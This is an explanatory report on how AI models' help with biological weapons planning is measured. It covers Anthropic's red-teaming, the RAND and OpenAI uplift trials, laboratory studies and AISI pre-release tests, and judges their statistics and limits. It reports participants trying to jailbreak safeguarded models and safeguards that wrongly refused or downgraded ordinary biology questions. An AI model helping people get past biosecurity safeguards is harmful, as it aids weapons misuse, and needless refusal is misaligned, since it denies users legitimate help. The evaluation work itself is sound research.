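Anthropic found signs that larger models were more capable in biology, and expected that access to tools would help them further. Gryphon's comparison also suggested that models were improving, since the simulated earlier versions did significantly worse on its questions. Casagrande thought that a year earlier, Gryphon would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that a year later, models that could truly help with misuse might already be available.

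The trend appears to have been real, but neither Anthropic nor Casagrande published how large the differences were, so outsiders couldn't check how steep it was or whether it was slowing. Casagrande was also extrapolating from correct answers to successful misuse, which might not improve at the same rate.

Anthropic tested two remedies in the same project. It changed the training process so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and reported that this meaningfully reduced harmful answers. It also tried classifiers that filter what passes through the system, and found that they made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert-level information that an attack requires. Even a filter that catches only some dangerous requests can leave an attacker without some of that information. Anthropic had already added both measures to its public model when it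 announced the results, but it gave no figures for how well they worked. It warned that they would do nothing about capable models with openly available weights, which anyone could adapt.

Gryphon also helped Anthropic decide what to train its models against. It held workshops in which more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed dangerous kinds of misuse and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Casagrande wanted developers to train their models to refuse to help with a wider range of threats than the most familiar scenario, in which someone builds a weapon.

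Casagrande cautioned that the questioning did not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable anybody, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or even a library. Finding out would require comparing people who had a model with people who did not, and Casagrande called the lack of sufficiently large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". Anthropic likewise listed a comparison with search engines as a very important experiment to run repeatedly. OpenAI carried out studies of this kind, as did RAND, working with Gryphon.

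### Testing the forecast of July 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic thought its models probably had a small effect on misuse, but that the effect was growing fairly fast. It worried that without mitigations the risk might become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". The two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

The forecast is hard to score because it is only that the risk "may" become real, and it concerns models without mitigations, while Anthropic has put safeguards on its public models. The absence of an attack therefore does not refute it. A fairer test is whether, by July 2026, a model without safeguards could have given a malicious person serious help.

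Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that some experts saw improvement in the latest model's knowledge, while others found too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from start to finish. In a small trial, novices with the model wrote somewhat better plans than those without it, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice and did not yet pose a substantially higher risk to national security.

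Casagrande had expected that, unless developers prevented it, the models of 2024 would make few enough errors to support a long scientific plan. Anthropic's evidence suggests that this prediction was too early. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. It still could not produce a plan that worked, so anyone judging by the benchmark alone would have overestimated the danger.

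Anthropic tightened its protections anyway when it launched Claude Opus 4 two months later, on 22 May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo (2025) that the model had outperformed its predecessors at advising novices in internal tests. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to hold back certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them. The stricter measures for Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3, included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information.

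That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) called the decision "precautionary". The company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. Its best evidence came from trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures.

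These were still only written plans. In 2024 Anthropic also ran a pilot in a real laboratory, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no benefit from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. With eight people, Anthropic could have detected only an enormous effect, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about uplift. A much larger laboratory trial published in 2026 found no significant difference on its main measure. The pilot did give Anthropic some reason to doubt the common reassurance that beginners will fail in a laboratory because so much of the skill is never written down.

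### The judgements of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for models that could help with existing kinds of weapon and CB-2 for models that could help with new ones. In June 2026 it treated its new model, Claude Mythos 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It described the CB-2 judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

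That comes close to fulfilling the forecast, because it describes serious help from a model without safeguards, less than three years after the prediction. But Anthropic was judging its own prediction, and it was describing well-resourced groups, whereas most of its experiments up to 2025 had concerned novices. The laboratory evidence about novices remains much weaker than the evidence from written plans. The forecast looks roughly right about the direction and timing, but whether the help would carry over into a real attack is unproven.

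As with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, met the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold (*System Card*, 2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

The threshold had changed that year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' policies, the older wording focused on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet. A model that could "significantly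 uplift" a well-resourced group sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

The evidence for these decisions still comes largely from people questioning models. MCNAIR, which externally reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Many tests with fixed answers had become too easy for models, but human testers could still find faults in the models' judgement.

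Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how much the method had developed since GPT-4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders marked their reports. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made subtle and pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating an idea's novelty.

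GPT-4's testers reported savings of several hours, while later graders estimated savings of weeks. The tasks were different and the later figure is an estimate, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. But the models were clearly saving people far more time than in 2023, although experts still had a low opinion of the resulting plans.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. He was also "not convinced" that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. This is a serious problem for expert probing in general, because experts can describe how the current model fails but have no obvious point at which to raise the alarm if each new model fails a little less.

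### Precaution and proof

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows that the company had lost confidence in its evidence of safety, not that the model was dangerous. A developer can lose that confidence because a model has become a real threat, or merely because it now passes the tests that used to separate harmless models from harmful ones. Either reason may justify stricter safeguards, since the possible harm is so large. But people who cite those safeguards as proof that AI can help novices build weapons are treating a risk that Anthropic could not rule out as one it had confirmed. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 in June 2026 was stronger, because the company said what it thought the model could do without safeguards.

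Safeguards also have drawbacks, mostly for people with ordinary questions. The public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 had been switching users to a less capable model even when they asked about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced such switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

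Records of actual misuse have the same ambiguity. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an account of malicious activity that it had disrupted since the previous December, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counted five case studies of dual-use biological research. The users were scientists, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic could not determine whether their work was legitimate, because vaccine research can look much like weapons research, but it stopped the work and banned accounts.

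## Whether a model helped more than the internet: the RAND and OpenAI studies

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who use the model with similar people who do the same task in the same time with only the internet. Questioning the model alone does not show how well people would have managed without it. Researchers also need to assign people to the two groups at random. If people could choose, the most skilled might all pick the model, and researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help.

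RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled comparison in January 2024, and in both, luck could have produced a fairly large difference between the groups. Random assignment evens out groups only on average, so in a small study one group may have better planners by luck. How large a difference luck could produce depends on how many people took part and how much they vary.

### RAND's fifteen teams

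In the summer of 2023, RAND had 45 researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). The researchers worked in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks to write one plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. RAND wrote four scenarios, with imagined attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

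Twelve of the fifteen teams formed the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a language model labeled LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, so that readers would not draw conclusions about a particular product. It aimed to give each of the twelve teams a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The teams could not use printed material, the dark web or non-English sources.

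Eight judges rated the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. Two of the eight worked at RAND and two at Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Anthropic's models. They scored each plan from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). After submitting their first scores, the judges met for two days. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained it, the judge who gave the highest replied, and then all of them scored the plan again.

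RAND combined the two ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. It chose this method because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. One team with LLM A received 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37. The internet-only team in the same scenario received 4.25 and 3.00, which gives 3.57. With ordinary averages, the teams would have scored 2.88 and 3.63, so the geometric mean widened the gap between them from 0.75 points to 1.20.

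The table gives the average scores for the twelve teams. The last column compares all eight teams that had a model with the four that did not.

| Rating | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both models together | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Viability (combined) | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

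Teams with a model did slightly worse, by 0.22 points. A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

### What RAND's result leaves open

RAND published every team's score, so readers can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups. The internet-only teams scored between 2.99 and 4.32, and the teams with a model between 1.98 and 5.11. With so few teams and so much variation, the rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from about -1.2 to +0.8 points. The data are therefore compatible with the models making the plans noticeably worse, making no difference, or making them noticeably better.

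A gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan from about 3.5 to 4.3. A plan needs a 7 to be "satisfactory" on RAND's scale, and none of the fifteen came close. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not make a typical plan workable, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit. An average is also an imperfect measure of danger, because one workable plan would matter more than any number of bad ones.

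Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is the smallest measured gap that would have reached significance. If a model really improved plans by 1.0 point, the measured gap would fall below that level about half the time by chance. The true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. RAND estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, and even that sample looks too small.

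The models' safeguards also affected the result. Mouton and colleagues found that LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users returned to ordinary searches. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. RAND did not test any model with its safeguards removed, so the study measured how much help people got from models with safeguards rather than how much relevant knowledge the models contained.

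The three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the same four scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of the fifteen. RAND added the last team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, when it saw others struggling to get useful answers. That team scored 5.24, the highest of all, but only four judges rated its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs and conversations with the team, it owed its score mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

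RAND took the range of scores, from 1.25 to 5.24, as a sign that a team's members mattered more than whether it had a model. This is plausible, but it also means that differences between people could easily have hidden a moderate effect of the models. The two inexperienced teams scored low, but they might have done even worse without a model. No comparable team worked with only the internet, so their scores do not show whether a model helps beginners.

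### An earlier account of the same experiment

In December 2023, a month before RAND published its report, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon described the experiment in a written statement for the US Senate. Casagrande reported that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that the two groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side. Casagrande added that the finding was preliminary because few teams had taken part.

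RAND's final figures do not support a significant operational gain. Teams with a model scored 0.31 points higher on operations than internet-only teams (p = 0.41). The whole advantage came from LLM A, whose users scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14), while LLM B's users scored 0.25 points lower (p = 0.56). Mouton and colleagues also point out that with two models and two ratings, a model had four chances to come out ahead, so doing so once could easily be luck.

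Neither document explains the discrepancy. Casagrande may have relied on scores from before the judges' discussion. That discussion could have removed the gap if it lowered some teams' scores more than others'. Casagrande may also have been referring only to LLM A, or have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. The three extra teams can't explain the discrepancy, because including them reduces the operational advantage to about 0.2 points.

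The final report is the better guide because it gives the scores and shows how RAND calculated the result. But it does not prove that Casagrande was wrong about the models. The rough 95% interval for the operational difference runs from -0.5 to +1.1 points, so a real gain of a full point is still possible. Readers of the Senate statement alone would have thought that a controlled experiment had already found uplift, though RAND's conclusion, read alone, might leave the impression that the experiment had ruled it out.

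### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it worked with Gryphon to recruit 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

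Gryphon wrote five research tasks, and each participant completed all of them in random order. People typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on a task, so the study measured how well they could find and assemble information, while RAND had studied whole plans developed over weeks. A virologist at Gryphon marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the marks. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken, and how difficult participants found each task.

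On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Part of these gains may reflect how language models write, since they produce long lists, whereas people often leave out details they have found. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low for everyone.

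The marking made accuracy a rather coarse measure, because participants who missed an early part of an answer got no credit for the more advanced parts that depended on it. OpenAI reasoned that the later parts would be useless in practice, which is true for someone who gets only one attempt. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that a person with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The score would then not show that the first person needed only one more correct answer.

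OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it treated as a sign of increased concern. More people reached that score with the model on almost all the tasks, but again the differences were not significant. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that this was too small to be conclusive.

OpenAI measured a mild effect, but its groups were too small to establish that the true effect was "at most" mild. With two groups of 25, the 95% interval around the difference extends more than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread) in each direction.

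### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI compared the groups separately on five measures for each of five tasks, making 25 comparisons for the experts and another 25 for the students. Even if the model had no effect, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 25 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 72%.

The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 comparisons, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.002. OpenAI applied the correction without stating how many comparisons it corrected for, and none of its results were significant. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, since it would not have needed the correction.

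Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote contained the main result. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI, in his view, had set out to answer an obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, so a single test of overall accuracy was the right one. He thought OpenAI had understated the risk, probably unintentionally, by dividing its evidence into small pieces.

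Marcus was largely right about the statistics. Averaging each person's accuracy over five tasks cancels some of the noise, so a test of the average is more sensitive than separate tests of each task, and closer to what the public wanted to know. But OpenAI reported five measures and did not say that it had chosen accuracy as the main one before it saw the data. If a critic picks out the favourable measure afterwards, the risk of a false alarm partly returns. The usual solution is to register one main measure before the experiment starts, and Marcus called for that in a larger follow-up.

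Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point level with the model than without it, and Marcus compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, which happens one time in 32. That comparison assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the group with the model happened to include stronger biologists, it would probably do better on every task for that reason alone.

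OpenAI agreed with much of the underlying concern. It wrote that conventional statistics are designed to limit false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. The correction affects whether the result counts as statistically significant, but the estimate for experts is 0.88 points either way. The most reasonable reading is that the research version of GPT-4 probably helped experts find information a little better, and that its effect on students is unclear.

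### Why experts and students are hard to compare

The experts appeared to gain more than three times as much accuracy as the students. This could be because an unreliable model helps experts more than novices, or because the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version with its safeguards.

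By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI observed that people with the standard model spent a lot of time trying to get past its safeguards. The research-only model differed in other ways too, such as writing longer lists and citing sources more readily, including some it had invented. The larger gain among experts could therefore come from their expertise, the absence of refusals, or these differences in style.

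The students were not typical beginners either. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. About half used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. For all these reasons, the study does not show that novices have little to gain from a model.

OpenAI could have separated the effects of expertise and safeguards by giving some experts the standard model and some students the research-only one. It restricted the research-only model to the vetted experts for security reasons. The comparison within each group is still fair because OpenAI randomly assigned who received a model.

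The research-only model may also explain why OpenAI's result looked a little more worrying than RAND's. OpenAI suggested this explanation, along with differences in tasks, scoring and sample size. RAND had no such model, and Walsh observed that funding nonprofit or academic researchers does not give them access to unreleased or modified models.

### Why the sample was small

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. With 25 people in each group, a test for improvement only has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a model ahead of about three quarters of those without one. If researchers correct for 25 comparisons, the same power requires an effect of about 1.05 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a model ahead of about 85% of those without one. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect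 only very large effects.

Detecting a smaller effect of 0.3 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 140 people in each group, or just over 300 after the correction. OpenAI had four groups, so it would have needed roughly 550 to 1,250 participants in total.

Recruiting so many people would have conflicted with OpenAI's security rules. All participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents and pass a criminal background check. They signed non-disclosure agreements and received training in dual-use research and confidentiality. Everyone worked in a live, supervised session of up to five hours. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data-analysis tools, which may have made the model less useful.

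The time limit probably had little effect on the results. Half of the participants finished in just over three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. But an attacker could spend months on the same work and make repeated attempts.

Another reason OpenAI kept the sample small was that every participant learns something about biological threats. Repeating the study with each new model would increase the number of people with that knowledge, and the number would grow faster if other developers did the same. Gryphon made each task about a different process and a different biological agent so that no one could combine the answers into a single plan, but OpenAI still wanted to expose as few people as it could without compromising the study.

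These precautions are sensible, but they make a reassuring result harder to trust. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but teaches more people about the subject. Confidentiality agreements and separate tasks reduce the danger from each participant, although participants still remember what they learned. RAND's sample was also small, because its 45 researchers worked in teams and produced only fifteen plans in a maximum of 3,600 hours.

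### Later trials on computers

By the end of 2025, some RAND researchers were much more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They based this on examples of what newer models could do. Their argument does not contradict the 2024 experiment, which compared older models with the internet, but it suggests that RAND's result was quickly going out of date.

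Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect with models from mid-2025. They gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, beginners with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

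The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. The beginners evidently failed to ask the right questions, or overruled good answers. Only ten of the trial's 57 participants answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, and they switched between working with and without models. A few participants also found questions from two of the public problem sets online. These weaknesses make the exact multiple doubtful, although an effect this large would be hard to explain by luck alone.

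In an even larger trial of written plans, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights found no uplift in biology that met their standard. The trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 139 of these people worked on biology. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, others had only the internet, and a third group planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

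Gupta and colleagues tried to settle how large a gain has to be before it matters, a question OpenAI had left open. They called uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised a plan. OpenAI's gain of 0.88 points for experts would have narrowly missed the size requirement. Only the uplift for radiological plans met the standard, and it no longer did after Amazon added safeguards.

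Fixing a threshold in advance stops a developer from explaining away an awkward result, but choosing 10% is still a judgement, because a smaller improvement could matter if many people had access to it. In the revision test, nobody revised a plan with only the internet, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day. This would tend to exaggerate uplift, which makes the negative result in biology somewhat more convincing.

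### From written answers to a real laboratory

All these trials judged people's written work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people's practical work in a fully equipped laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to complete five tasks modelled on work with viruses, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them the goals and trained them in safety, but gave them no instructions for the experiments.

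Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The researchers preregistered their main measure, the share of participants who completed a central sequence of three tasks. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%; p = 0.759). Because so few people succeeded, the result is very imprecise, with a 95% interval running from about a quarter of the internet-only group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

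The researchers had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the sequence, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their trial had more participants than OpenAI's and a better design, but the work was so difficult that it too had little statistical power.

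Other measures favoured the models. People with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 points where the researchers tracked progress. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small disadvantage. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is suggestive at best. Together, the results point to a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

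Participants' opinions were also evidence against a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. During the trial, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues had found a fourfold gain in accuracy with models of the same generation. The two figures can't be directly compared, because one concerns answers to problems and the other success in a laboratory. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the advantage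 models give in computer-based tasks may disappear when beginners have to carry out the work.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners' lack of unwritten laboratory skills was only part of the reason. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The participants' notebooks also showed that many had made a planning mistake before the hands-on work began, so some of what looked like poor laboratory technique was bad planning. The original records had counted these participants' choices as correct.

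Bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That remains a prediction until someone repeats the experiment with newer models, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026.

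### A changing comparison group

The internet-only group is also becoming harder to create. Hong and colleagues had to block language models on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in the internet group still admitted to using AI tools occasionally. Such a group shows what people could do before language models existed, so it is the right comparison for measuring the total effect of AI. It is less useful for deciding whether to release one more model, because an attacker can already use existing models.

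For that decision, the developer Reflection compared its model, Beam, with another company's existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans with either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam. The plans written with Beam scored lower. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what people could already obtain, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helped. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, each can find little added risk while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

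## What government institutes tested before release

Developers ran or paid for many of the trials that compared how people performed with and without a model, so they could choose which model to test, what comparison to make and when to publish. UK AISI and US AISI designed their own tests, but before a release they could test only what a developer agreed to show them.

### Access by agreement

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, endorsed outside testing before and after a model's deployment, but no company promised to provide a particular model. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments and companies recognised that governments had a growing role in making sure this testing took place.

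In April 2024, the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would develop a shared approach to testing. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes plans to hold at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and to share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. The mention of contracts suggests that a developer's terms with one institute could limit what that institute told the other.

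UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and sent the results to US AISI, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, called this "a rare move". Hersey understood that UK AISI had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If so, OpenAI and Meta had not supplied any in the seven months since the summit.

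US AISI signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the work would build on the British test of Claude.

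This testing was voluntary. Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that a year later, no rules required developers to share their models for testing. Time magazine confirmed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* that Google DeepMind, one of the first companies to cooperate, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the British institute access beforehand. A spokesperson said the company did share the model with the institute, but this does not replace testing before release.

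### How the joint tests worked

The first model for which both institutes published results was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks, which seems fair because each institute ran its own tests, though it consulted the other on methods and interpretation.

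US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff testing Sonnet began with trial runs on a development set, practice tasks separate from the main test. They read the results to find faults that might have made the model look less capable than it was, and adjusted the prompts and the software around the model to correct them. Then they ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results, fixing a few bugs they found in the test tasks, and wrote their report.

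The separate practice tasks guard against inflated scores. If staff had tuned the prompts on the real questions, the score would have overstated how well the model could do on other questions.

The institutes had to run the full tests on o1 twice. The version they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, reduced the faults further and repeated the full tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one.

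The institutes say only that they had access for a limited period. They date the version of Sonnet they tested to 10 October. If Anthropic supplied it that day, the institutes had at most twelve days to test it before the public release.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, set out how much testing the institute hoped to fit into such a period. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they produced worrying results, staff would spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including some expert red-teaming. A large jump in capability would call for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which could take several weeks. Twelve days would be enough for the automated tests and perhaps some manual work, but not for an uplift trial.

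Both developers received initial findings before releasing their models. The results on Sonnet became public on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and those on o1 on 18 December, nearly two weeks after release.

### The American biology results

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research work, such as interpreting the figures and tables in scientific papers. It used five of the benchmark's eight categories, which contain 1,166 questions, and compared the models with biologists who had doctoral-level training. In the o1 exercise, specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

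The human experts could use software in two of the five categories, so US AISI gave the models programming tools for those questions. With these tools, Sonnet scored well below the experts in three categories, about level with them on reading tables, and slightly above them in one of the two categories where it had tools. Without tools, it scored well below them in every category except reading tables.

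In US AISI's tests, o1 seemed weaker than the experts in four categories and about level with them on tables. In the category where Sonnet had outperformed the experts, o1 came close to them when given tools but did not surpass them. This may reflect o1's trouble using tools rather than less knowledge of biology. The institutes had also tuned their software mainly for Claude in the earlier exercise, and they warned that such factors could make differences between models arbitrary.

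The scores also depended on how many times US AISI asked each question. When it asked o1 each question in the smallest category 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts. US AISI did not try this on the largest category, which has 600 questions, because of the cost. An attacker willing to pay for repeated attempts might therefore get better answers than the main scores suggest.

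Some of the differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The smallest category has only 33 questions, so for a model that gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. In the largest category it is about 4 points. The human scores are also partly estimates. US AISI required the models to answer every question but let the experts skip questions, and it credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each one they skipped.

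A multiple-choice test can also overstate a model's knowledge, because the model can eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. To check this, US AISI rewrote 200 questions so that the models had to supply the answer themselves. Scores generally fell, although many of o1's wrong answers were nearly correct.

LAB-Bench also does not directly test for the danger that concerned the two governments. In the Sonnet report, the institutes wrote that the published biology tests covered only practical research tasks, not a model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with plainly dangerous work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, similarly described LAB-Bench as a very broad test of whether a model can be a useful research assistant, and thought a harder virology test was substantially more informative. Expert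 virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on that test, even on questions in their own specialties.

### What UK AISI kept back

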